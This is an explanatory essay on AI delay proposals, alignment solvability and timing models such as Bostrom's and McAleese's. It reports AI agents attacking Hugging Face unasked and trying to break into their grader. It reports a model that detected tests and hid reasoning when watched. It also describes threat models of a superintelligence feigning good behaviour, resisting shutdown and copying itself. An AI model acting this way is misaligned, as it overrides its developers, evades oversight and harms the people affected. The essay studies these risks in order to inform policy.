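# Does delaying advanced AI help only if alignment can be solved, and should safety-minded developers be the ones to build it?

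## What delaying AI and aligning it mean

Proposals to delay advanced artificial intelligence (AI) aim to postpone building systems more capable than today's, usually so that researchers can first learn how to make such systems do what people intend. Supporters include AI researchers, company executives and legislators. They disagree about how long a delay should last, whom it should bind, and whether the companies most worried about the danger should stop building these systems or try to build them before anyone else does.

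The *frontier* is the set of the most capable AI systems at a given time, which a handful of companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, build. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a system that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. A *superintelligence* is far more capable than people at nearly all of it. There is no agreed test for whether a system has reached either level.

*Alignment* means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or humanity intend, even when it is more capable than they are. This is difficult partly because developers train goals into a model instead of programming them directly. They train it on enormous amounts of text, reward the behaviour they want, and adjust the model's internal numbers until it earns more reward. A model that behaves well in training may still have a different goal from the one intended, and the difference may show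 only in situations that training didn't cover. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, nobody had asked the agents to attack those targets, and they also tried to break into the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but he argues that an equally misaligned and more capable group could have caused a catastrophe.

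Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and repairing it. This only works if people can notice the fault and then change the machine or switch it off. A misaligned superintelligence might prevent both. Whatever its goal is, it will achieve less of it if people replace the goal or shut the system down. A system that plans far ahead therefore has a reason to stop them, and the easiest way to begin is to behave well while people are watching. Once it has copied itself to other computers, or runs things that people depend on, its makers may be unable to intervene.

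Safety testers have already seen a mild form of the first problem. According to Luisa Rodriguez's *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), OpenAI's model Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested. When testers told it that somebody was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. Neither finding proves that Astra has hidden aims, but both make hidden aims harder to rule out.

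Some researchers doubt that correction would fail. In the discussion under *Plan 1 and Plan 2* (2025), an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, one participant was still unsure that it would, because current models appear to understand *corrigibility*, the readiness to accept correction, reasonably well, and developers could perhaps stop raising capability before corrigibility breaks down. That may be right, but it assumes that someone can hold capability at a chosen level, which is already a kind of delay.

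### Kinds of delay

In a *pause*, developers stop training systems more capable than the present frontier. Models already on the market keep running, which Rodriguez stresses because many people take "slow down AI" to mean shutting down ChatGPT. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a mock dialogue on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates another confusion. One speaker keeps proposing a pause that the United States and China would both join and could both verify, and the other keeps replying that America cannot stop alone. The second speaker is describing a *unilateral* stop, which a company, a country or an employee makes without waiting for others. A unilateral stop need not be permanent. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a version in which a company halts frontier training, moves its staff to alignment and product work, and resumes if its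 rivals do not follow.

In a *slowdown*, training continues more slowly. Amodei calls this "pacing," in which developers would take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

A *required waiting period* puts a fixed gap between two steps of development. Its main target is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks for a legal speed limit on that process, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop a more advanced one. With a 90-day gap, models that each help build the next could go through about four generations a year, however fast they work. Where people still do most of the building and a generation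 already takes many months, the same rule would add little delay. Anthropic has begun its own trial with a 14-day gap, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* (2026), and has separately delayed the first stage of training for its next flagship model by at least six weeks.

Delays also differ in how they end. A waiting period ends on a set date, while other proposals end the delay only when a condition is met, so nobody can say beforehand how long it will last. Another LessWrong essay, *Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety?*, proposes postponing AGI until alignment is good enough, which its author expects "anywhere between soon and never". In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025), the physicist Max Tegmark would allow no superintelligence until it can meet agreed safety standards, and notes that people dispute whether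 it ever could. Two American legislators, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, have gone further with a bill that Common Dreams describes as a permanent ban.

The effect of a delay also depends on what it covers. If developers stop training but chipmakers and researchers carry on, computing power and better methods accumulate unused. This *overhang* could allow a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, raised this objection to *Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety?*, and its author conceded that it needed more thought.

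### The two claims

The first claim is that delay helps only if alignment can be solved. If nobody can align a superintelligence, a delay that ends with somebody building one only postpones the disaster. "Can be solved" may mean solvable at all or solvable in the time available, and *Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety?* distinguishes the two. Two added years do little for a problem that needs twenty, unless the delay can be extended. Even if alignment is solvable, delay helps only if somebody uses the added time to solve it and the people who build the system use the solution.

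Delaying AI may help even if alignment can't be solved, because it also gives society time to deliberate and adapt. Amodei wants time for public deliberation about AI as well as for research. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes a widely held view that AI will very soon strain computer security, defences against biological attack and political life, and that society will need much longer to adapt. However, a superintelligence that nobody can align might later cancel these benefits of delay.

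The second claim is that safety-minded developers are more likely than others to solve alignment and to apply the solution. A *safety-minded developer* is an organisation that builds frontier AI and gives preventing catastrophe as a main reason for doing so; Anthropic is the usual example. Alexander calls such companies, and individuals who take the problem equally seriously, "alignment-pilled". According to Amodei, a developer's attitude could affect how carefully it trains a model, how well it can see what is happening inside the model, and whether it holds the model back when something looks wrong. Holding a model back is a matter of application, and a company that excels at the research could still fail to do it with a competitor a few weeks behind. The claim is comparative, so it could be true even if safety-minded developers would probably fail.

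How much a person must rely on each claim depends on what they expect developers to do. If nobody can stop some company or country from continuing, a delay that binds only careful developers shortens their *lead*, the time by which they are ahead, and makes it more likely that a careless one builds the decisive system. *Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety?* lists this as one of five objections to postponement and responds by proposing a treaty that would bind all the likely builders. Anyone who thinks such a treaty is hopeless can still hope to influence who builds the system first, but doing so is worthwhile only if the second claim is true.

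Now suppose that every developer would fail, the careful ones included. Replacing one builder with another then changes very little, and the hope lies in time. People who think this way need alignment to be solvable in the time they gain, or else they need a delay that never ends. A common ground for their pessimism, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, is the belief that alignment means hitting a very precise target on the first try. (SURA is Alexander's abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", a strategy he opposes.)

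Few people hold either position in so pure a form. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* sorts the field by whether people work to stop the race through international agreement or to make it go well while it lasts, and emphasises that one person can support both. Alexander does. He calls a coordinated global pause Plan A and has a fallback, Plan C. As Buterin summarises Plan C, the companies convinced that alignment matters widen their lead, pause together just before AI becomes superintelligent in a dangerous way, put all their effort into making one system safe, and release it just before the others catch up. Plan C therefore also includes a delay, which can last only as long as the lead, and its supporters need both claims. Amodei's position also depends on alignment being solvable. He believes that people can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

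### Where the ideas came from

The argument predates the companies at its centre. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist, drew up proposals for a general AI in 1997 and wanted to press ahead as fast as possible. He thought that if humanity survived until the Singularity, when greater-than-human intelligence takes over the course of events, the result would be too intelligent to go wrong. By 2001 he had noticed the problem of building what he called *friendly AI*, a highly capable AI whose goals are good for humanity, but he kept going. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recounts that in late 2002 he worked out what the 1997 proposals would have done if carried out, and concluded that they would have been lethal. He decided to stop and to say that he did not yet know how to build such an AI.

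Yudkowsky admits that he used to say that projects indifferent to safety would overtake anyone who slowed down to work on it. He came to suspect that people who say this can vividly imagine losing a race, but that the prospect of their own fatal mistake doesn't seem real to them. Being the best project available was no protection, he wrote, because he was "not being graded on a curve". The only rule that would have saved him was to wait until he positively knew it was safe to proceed. This is a reason for developers not to treat being better than their rivals as sufficient, but it leaves open what a careful developer should do when someone else is about to take the same risk.

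Readers immediately pressed him on that point. One commented that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on solving friendliness first would probably not be the first to build AGI. Another told Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, that there is no point in arriving sooner without knowing that the plan leads somewhere good, and that outrunning other dangers matters only for someone who can deliver a better outcome.

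The philosopher Nick Bostrom had by then made the order in which technologies arrive the basis of a general principle. *Differential technological development*, which he proposed in a 2002 paper on existential risks and discussed again in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that the protection arrives first. It doesn't require preventing the dangerous technology forever. In AI the protective technology is alignment, so the length of a delay is a poor measure of its value. A pause that also froze alignment research would make alignment no more likely to arrive first. The principle is hard to apply because the same work can advance both alignment and the dangerous technology. One commenter on *Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety?* warned that researchers might be unable to make much progress on safety without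 coming closer to AGI.

In September 2026 three heads of leading companies, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, joined the calls for a slower pace, as TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (2026) reported. President Trump refused, citing the American lead over China, and Beijing called the appeals fearmongering. On 8 October *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), a letter from Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, to the researchers he had trained, called on frontier employees who put safety first to resign. Alexander's post against SURA followed, and in November Mowshowitz, Irving and Buterin each published a reply. All of them take the danger seriously. Ben Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026) quotes Alexander's answer to Buterin that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes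 governments and his second is a pause among the companies that take alignment most seriously. They disagree about what those companies and their employees should do while neither pause exists, and about whether Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* (2026) is right to look for leverage among the staff who stay.

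## When delay pays: the argument as a calculation

The case for delay rests on four premises:

1. If somebody launched a superintelligence today, there would be a substantial risk of catastrophe.
2. Research done during a delay would lower that risk.
3. The reduction would be worth more than the delay costs, including the lives that an aligned system could have saved in the meantime.
4. The delay would not raise the risk in some other way, for example by letting a careless developer take the lead or by building up an overhang.

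If all four premises are true, delaying is better than building now. The claim that delay helps only if alignment can be solved concerns the second premise. It means that if research can't lower the risk, nothing else about a delay could justify it. This is true for most starting levels of risk, but not for the highest. Even when research can lower the risk, it may do so too slowly to be worth waiting for, so knowing whether alignment can be solved isn't enough to decide whether to wait.

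### Four conditions in one phrase

The phrase "alignment can be solved" covers four separate conditions. A working method has to exist, and researchers have to find it before the delay ends. They also have to be able to tell that it works, and whoever builds the system has to use it, even if doing so adds expense, reduces performance or takes longer.

For delay to succeed by solving alignment, all four conditions must hold, so the chance of success is the product of their probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. Suppose someone puts the chance that a method exists at 80%, that researchers find it in time at 50%, that they can recognise it at 70%, and that the builder uses it at 70%. None of these estimates is especially low, but their product is only about 20%.

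More time mainly raises the chance of finding the method. If a longer delay raises that chance from 50% to 75%, the overall figure rises from about 20% to 29%. If a competitor is close behind and the builder has only a 20% chance of using what researchers find, the same extra time raises the overall figure from 5.6% to 8.4%, a gain less than a third as large. Someone who expects builders to ignore the research should therefore care less about how long a delay lasts and more about who is building, or what the law requires them to do.

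Failures of recognition are the hardest to notice. Researchers who have found no working method know it and can ask for more time. But if researchers mistake a faulty method for a working one, the delay ends early and the builder launches with confidence.

The other 80% in the example includes some outcomes short of catastrophe, since present training methods might turn out to be good enough by luck, or a misaligned system might do limited damage. To decide how long to wait, we need to know the total risk of catastrophe and how fast it falls with delay.

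### A simple model

Let p₀ be the risk of catastrophe if somebody launched a superintelligence today, and let r be *safety progress*, the share of the remaining risk that each year of research removes. After t years of delay,

risk = p₀(1 − r)ᵗ

People go on dying while advanced AI is delayed. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, or about 0.75% of the world's population each year. If an aligned superintelligence could cure most diseases and reverse ageing, many of those people would have lived had it arrived a year earlier. If a death from waiting is exactly as bad as a death in an AI catastrophe, another year of delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk of that catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points.

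Suppose the risk starts at 30% and safety progress removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first year of delay cuts the risk to 27%, a gain of 3 points against a loss of 0.75 from waiting. The gain shrinks each year as the remaining risk falls. After about 13 years the risk is down to 7.5%, and another year would remove only 0.75 points, so further delay brings no net gain.

With safety progress of 1% a year, the first year of delay gains 0.3 points from lower risk and still loses 0.75, so even a one-year delay is a net loss. Alignment is not hopeless in this case, because the risk keeps falling for as long as research continues. But the risk takes almost 70 years to halve, and about half of the people alive today would be dead by then. At a starting risk of 30%, no delay is worthwhile unless safety progress exceeds 2.5% a year.

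Faster progress can mean a shorter wait. If research removes 50% of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is a little over four years, because by then nearly all the risk is gone. At 5% a year the best delay is about 13 years, much the same as at 10%, but it leaves a risk of around 15% instead of 7.5%. After subtracting the deaths during the wait, the net benefit of a 13-year delay is about 13 percentage points at the 10% rate and about 5 at the 5% rate. Two people who disagree about the rate of progress can therefore agree on how long a pause should last but disagree widely about how much it would help.

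These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured r. The model counts everyone who dies during the delay as someone an earlier launch would have saved, but with a 30% risk, an earlier launch would have had only a 70% chance of saving them. Correcting for this moves the best delay from 13 years to about 14. The model also holds the death rate at 0.75%, although people alive today will die at a rising rate as they age, which makes the later years of a long delay more harmful. Finally, it assumes that safety progress is constant and that the fourth premise is true.

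The formula also lets the risk fall towards zero, which assumes that a working alignment method exists and that the builder will use it. Suppose instead that research can't remove 10 of the 30 percentage points of risk, because alignment may be impossible or the builder may ignore the result. If research removes a tenth of the other 20 points each year, the best delay falls to about nine years, with a 17.5% risk at launch. More pessimism about alignment can therefore shorten the best delay, unless it is so great that nobody should launch at all.

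### If research achieves nothing

If r is zero, the risk never changes. At a starting risk of 30%, delay then only does harm, because 0.75% of people die each year and the eventual launch is as dangerous as an immediate one. In this range, the claim that delay helps only if alignment can be solved is correct.

At a risk of 100%, the result reverses. People who die of ordinary causes during the delay lose nothing, since the launch would not have saved them, and everyone else gains a year of life for each year of delay. Never building is best, but even a ten-year delay that ends in disaster gives most of the world ten more years. The claim that delay helps only if alignment can be solved therefore fails in exactly the case where alignment can't be solved and building AI would kill everyone.

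The result must change somewhere between 30% and 100%. To find where, we have to compare years of life instead of counting deaths, because if nobody ever builds a superintelligence, everyone now alive will eventually die too.

### Bostrom's timing models

Bostrom makes this comparison for people who are alive today. He leaves out future generations, along with what he calls arcane considerations, such as the possibility that we live in a simulation. He gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. After a successful launch, he assumes, everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If a launch kills everyone at once with probability x, launching now gives more expected years than never launching when

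(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds as long as x is below about 97%.

This limit depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life afterwards were also twice as good. Someone who doubts that superintelligence would end ageing may therefore prefer never to build it if the risk is above one in three. The 97% limit compares launching now with never launching. Waiting may be better than either, so launching at 90% risk could still be unwise.

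His second model adds waiting. It has the same falling risk as the simple model above, but it counts expected years of life before and after the launch. The best delay is

t* = (1/k) × ln[p₀(m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and k is safety progress expressed as a continuous rate, −ln(1 − r). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives results for a wide range of cases, including these:

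| Safety progress per year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

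The top row covers the case where alignment is hopeless. It contains no finite delays, because without safety progress the choice is between going ahead now and never going ahead. The longest delays occur when the starting risk is very high and safety progress is slow but real.

For a starting risk of 30% and 10% progress, Bostrom's formula gives a delay of about four and a half years, compared with 13 in the simple model. Most of the gap comes from the death rate. Bostrom assumes a constant rate that leaves people an average of 40 years to live, which works out to 2.5% a year, more than three times the actual rate. Because the world's population is young, most of its deaths are decades away. The constant rate counts many of these later deaths in the first years of a delay, so his shorter delays are probably too short even on his own view of what matters.

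Bostrom then considers people who value benefits less the further off they are. If they discount the future by 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today, so the 1,400-year gain shrinks. With a starting risk of 50% and no safety progress, this changes the best choice from launching now to never launching. If life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life today, launching now is best again. Two people who agree that alignment work can't reduce a 50% launch risk can still disagree about a permanent ban because they value distant years differently.

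He also accounts for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying on the spot, so he gives additional years less weight as a life gets longer. With the same 3% discount and doubled quality of life, the best delay for a starting risk of 50% and 10% annual progress is now 8.4 years. Launching is then the best choice even though the risk is still about 21% and the model includes risk aversion, which shows how heavily the result depends on the hoped-for lifespans.

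#### Pausing late

Bostrom expects safety progress to speed up when AGI becomes available and then slow down. Before AGI exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which of their results will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can study it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He assumes progress of 70% a year for the first three or four months after AGI becomes available, 25% a year for another year, 5% or 10% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that.

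If AGI is five years away and safety progress until then is 5% a year, the best pause after AGI arrives is about nine months at a starting risk of 20% and 1.3 years at 50%. Many of the scenarios give 1.3 years because the fast safety progress ends at that point.

When Bostrom also lets the decision-maker choose when AGI arrives, the best plan in the 50% case is to skip the five-year wait, pause for 1.3 years and launch. The launch would then come 3.7 years before AGI had been due to arrive. He calls this policy "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should hurry to AGI, then stop before releasing it widely. Most advocates of delay would rather slow down sooner. The burst of progress is Bostrom's own assumption, and without it the main reason to hurry is the death toll from waiting. The plan also needs someone who can stop once AGI arrives, and he estimates that the leading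 developer is at most a few months ahead of its rivals.

#### Testing before launch

The models so far assume that the decision-maker knows the risk. Bostrom also considers a version where the risk is unknown, which bears directly on whether people can recognise a safe system. The true risk when AGI arrives is one of seven values between 1% and 99%, all equally likely. Each time research has cut the risk by another fifth, the developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe usually fails, but one with a 20% chance passes four times out of five, so developers learn little from a pass about whether the risk is 10% or 20%.

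Even such crude tests help, because the developers can launch after good results and wait after bad ones instead of fixing a launch date in advance. In the scenario where AGI is five years away and research removes 10% of the risk each year until then, testing doubles the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another scenario, testing shortens the pause by two years and slightly raises the risk. Overall, testing always increases expected value, but by less than 4%.

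Real tests could be worse than Bostrom's, in which the systems don't try to pass. A model that can detect when it is being tested, as OpenAI's Astra sometimes could, might pass at a rate unrelated to how dangerous it is, and a run of passes would then mislead the developers. Bostrom adds that testing is useful only if decision-makers let the results change what they do.

#### Who pays for waiting

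Most of the people who die during a delay will be old or ill. A healthy 20-year-old can wait ten years for a safer launch and will very probably live to see it, while someone who is 85 probably won't. People whose lives are hard also have less to lose if an early launch goes wrong. Bostrom concludes that giving priority to the worst off favors an earlier launch than treating everyone's interests alike. Many people would give up some of their own chances for their grandchildren, but the young also care about their parents, and Bostrom expects the two effects to roughly cancel out.

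Better medicine would make waiting less harmful. In one of Bostrom's examples, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years, without AGI. A 50-year delay would then do them less harm than a ten-year delay would today. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although it could change the best date for AGI by decades. By this reasoning, taxing AI companies to pay for research on ageing would support delay in two ways, since the tax could slow AI development and the research could make waiting less harmful.

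A delay can also go wrong in ways that none of these models include. Bostrom lists more than a dozen, including a pause that comes too early and discredits later ones, one that exempts the military, one that moves the work to less careful countries, and one that becomes a permanent ban. He says his models don't support any particular policy on their own.

Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong mostly criticized its moral starting point. Jan Kulveit objected that living people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves; they also want their children to have good lives and the world not to end. Another commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity on a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago if they had. Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse the perspective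 as a complete view, but that it is worth working out because it may be part of a better view.

A third reader pointed out that some outcomes are worse than death. If the powerful align a superintelligence to themselves, large numbers of people could end up in permanent servitude. Accounting for such outcomes would lengthen the delays. On the other side, Bostrom mentions that a misaligned superintelligence might leave many people alive.

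### Counting future generations

By contrast, McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, counts only existential catastrophes among the harms of delay. These are events, such as human extinction, that would permanently destroy humanity's prospects. He leaves out ordinary deaths that occur during a delay.

McAleese starts by guessing that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing such a catastrophe. He bases this on a figure between two other estimates. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk from AI this century at 10%, but he assumed that humanity would work hard to reduce it. With no alignment work at all, McAleese thinks the risk could be 90% or more. He then guesses that each year of research lowers the risk by about one percentage point, so alignment would take about 50 years to solve.

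McAleese compares this with what he calls state risks, which build up for as long as humanity remains exposed to them. Using Ord's estimates, he puts natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes at 0.0001% a year. Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural pandemics bring the total to about 0.003%. A year of delay thus removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds. McAleese stresses how uncertain his guess about research is, but even if it were a hundred times too high, a year's delay would still be worthwhile.

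The comparison gets closer once he includes new technologies. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other man-made dangers add up to about 8% this century, nearly as much as his figure for AI. An aligned superintelligence might protect people from these dangers, so if it came first, humanity would have only one dangerous transition to survive. Spread evenly over the century, 8% is 0.08% a year, still much less than one percentage point. But the risks may not be spread evenly, and they may grow. McAleese says a thousand-year wait would be acceptable if state risks were the only concern, but other technologies make a delay of centuries unwise unless they slow down too.

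The best length of delay depends heavily on which harms of waiting are counted. Suppose the starting risk is 50% and research removes 2% of the remaining risk each year, which in the first year is McAleese's one percentage point. If the loss from waiting is measured in life-years for people now alive, as Bostrom measures it, the best choice is to launch at once. If the loss is the 0.75% of people who die each year, the best delay is about 14 years. If it is only the yearly chance of some other existential catastrophe, including one caused by the new technologies, the best delay is about 120 years.

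#### The astronomical waste argument

People who leave ordinary deaths out of the calculation still think those deaths matter, but they think humanity's future far outweighs them. The reasoning goes back to Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. Humanity's future could be extremely long and contain far more people than are alive now. If it could last a billion years, a ten-year delay in reaching a good future would lose one part in a hundred million of it. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would gain one part in a hundred, a million times as much. On these numbers, that reduction would be worth a delay of up to ten million years.

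This removes most of the downside of waiting, but other existential risks still build up. A permanent ban might also lose much of the future the delay was meant to protect, if people can't reach it without superintelligence. On this argument, a very long delay that eventually ends is better than a permanent one, unless a launch would almost certainly end in doom.

It also depends on the disputed moral view that the absence of people who might have lived is a loss comparable to the death of people who do live. Someone who thinks morality concerns only those who exist, or who will exist anyway, can reject the step and go back to counting the deaths of the living.

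#### Barnett's objection

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett accepts that future lives matter but rejects the argument as it applies to AI. An asteroid that wiped out humanity would leave nothing behind, but a misaligned superintelligence that did so would survive and might build a civilisation that lasts for billions of years and contains vast numbers of thinking, feeling beings. He argues that this future is not obviously worth less than a human one to someone who cares impartially about well-being. The assumption that it is worth nothing relies on a preference for the human species, which the utilitarian form of the argument was supposed to exclude.

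If he is right, the calculation no longer includes the enormous loss, only the interests of people alive today. Barnett gives an example in which the risk of catastrophe is 2% and a ten-year pause would halve it. The pause would lower the risk by one percentage point, but at about 68 million deaths a year, some 680 million people, or 8.3% of the world's population, would die during it.

One reply is that future generations of humans will probably care about many of the things we care about, because they will share much of our biology and culture, whereas a system that has just killed everyone has given strong evidence that it doesn't. The system may also have no experiences, in which case its civilisation could be immense and contain no well-being. Barnett answers that AI systems learn from human writing and may resemble us more than his critics expect. He adds that we don't know what their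 future would be like, so it might also be better than ours. This second point is weak, because most possible goals have nothing to do with anyone's well-being, and a goal that developers failed to choose is therefore unlikely to produce much of it. He is more convincing when he says that most advocates of delay assume this without arguing for it.

Other critics reply that they never claimed to be impartial in Barnett's sense. They value the survival of humanity, just as people value their families, and see no reason to apologise for it. Barnett accepts that this position is consistent. He is partial too, giving special weight to particular people who are alive now, but he doubts that most people care about the species in the abstract nearly as much as they care about their relatives.

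We can answer his arithmetic without settling any of this. To halve a risk in ten years, safety research has to cut it by about 6.7% a year, so his example is fairly optimistic about research. The pause fails in his example because the starting risk is only 2%. At a starting risk of 30%, the same pause would remove 15 percentage points of risk against the same 8.3% loss, and people alive today would gain from it even if nobody else counted. The gain and the loss are equal at a starting risk of about 17%. Barnett himself thinks speeding up is the sensible personal choice for people who put the risk below about 15%, and he agrees that delay is rational for those who think it is high.

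## The case for delaying until alignment is solved, however long that takes

People who want the longest delays mostly think that building a superintelligence today would be extremely dangerous and that current research is reducing the danger only slowly. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligence built with anything like today's techniques and understanding would cause human extinction. They think people could eventually solve alignment but are nowhere near doing so.

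### Getting it right the first time

Yudkowsky separates two difficulties. The first is a deadline, because chips improve and methods spread. Within a few years after one developer can build a system that could kill everyone, several others will be able to. The second is that alignment has to work on the *first critical try*, the first time a system is powerful enough to take over if its goals are wrong. Researchers can experiment on weaker systems as often as they like, but the first real test of their method is the first system that could get away with misbehaving, and if the method failed, nobody would be left to learn from it.

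Delay removes only the deadline, so however long researchers wait, they will need enough theory to predict how a system will behave on the first critical try, in conditions they have never tested. Engineers can sometimes do this. NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, in 1976, succeeded, but its engineers understood gravity, heat and rockets well enough to calculate most of what would happen, and nobody can make a comparable calculation for an AI model.

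MIRI's governance researchers point out that nobody can adjust a model's internal numbers by hand to give it a chosen goal (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). Developers also keep failing at easier problems. Users can still trick frontier models into producing forbidden material, and models lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts to stop them. This is good evidence that present methods are unreliable, but it doesn't show how long better ones will take to develop. A field without an accepted theory might find one in five years or in fifty, and Scher and colleagues say only that the halt they propose could last "potentially decades".

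### What MIRI's treaty would stop

The United States and China would lead the agreement and use incentives or sanctions to bring in other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if America paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about other countries, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that one country should not stop alone and fall behind. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, they call for major powers to declare themselves willing to halt, with enough of them doing so that none is put at a disadvantage.

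The treaty would limit training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The limit is low enough that developers could not legally repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. They could keep running models they had already trained.

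To enforce the limit, governments would locate the world's AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Inspectors would have physical access to the chips, at least until engineers could build reliable monitoring into the hardware. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. Without that ban, better methods would let developers build ever more capable models within the same limit. If sanctions failed to stop a forbidden project, members could disrupt it.

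Scher and colleagues accept that during such a delay the world would lose useful technology, the United States would give up its lead, industry and investors would lose money, and inspections might expose secrets. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the delay, because societies impose strict rules on industries whose risks are hundreds of times smaller.

A 10% risk is a strong reason to act, but not necessarily to wait decades. Over 25 years, deaths from ordinary causes would equal almost a fifth of the world's present population, while the delay could lower the risk by at most ten percentage points. Justifying a halt that long requires either a much higher estimate of the risk, like Yudkowsky and Soares's, or a concern for future generations that outweighs the deaths during the wait.

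### Making people smarter

If alignment is too hard for today's researchers, giving them more time may achieve little. Yudkowsky and Soares would therefore use the halt to enhance human intelligence and have the enhanced people solve the problem. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, calls this "pause and enhance" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He expects it to take more than a decade, even if AI helped with the biology. Scientists would have to develop the enhancement and apply it to people, who would then have to do the alignment research at the speed of a biological brain.

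*Whole brain emulation* might make the last step faster. Scientists would copy the working structure of a person's brain into a computer, accurately enough to preserve their abilities and motives. Such copies could think quickly and work in large numbers. Carlsmith believes the technology is far off, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly, so a large programme could speed it up.

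Enhancement would change how the value of a delay grows over time. Suppose the starting risk is 95%, ordinary researchers remove 1% of the remaining risk each year, and after 25 years enhanced researchers take over and remove 20% a year. The risk is still 74% after the first 25 years, but it falls below 3% over the next 15. Someone who expects this pattern will see little value in a two-year pause and a great deal in a forty-year one.

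Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, doubts that enhancement matters so much. In a discussion of the project's *AI 2040*, he warned that exceptionally clever people might race to superintelligence faster. His critic imagined a world where everyone's intelligence was three standard deviations lower, which would put the average person at an IQ of about 55. People in that world, the critic argued, would probably never notice the danger of superintelligence, so we should expect people as far above us to see options that we can't. Kokotajlo agreed that enhancing everyone would be a much bigger change, but thought it almost impossible within 30 years and unlikely within 60. The critic's comparison is persuasive about how much intelligence matters, but few governments would agree to a halt expected to last two generations.

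### Plan A: slow down, then use AI to solve alignment

The AI Futures Project also thinks alignment will take years, but it would have AI systems do much of the work. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (1 December 2026), Eli Lifland, a researcher at the project, disputes Amodei's suggestion that the right choices could make the risk "very small" without much international coordination. Lifland believes that making the risk that small would take "many years" of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would have America resume as slowly as it could without losing.

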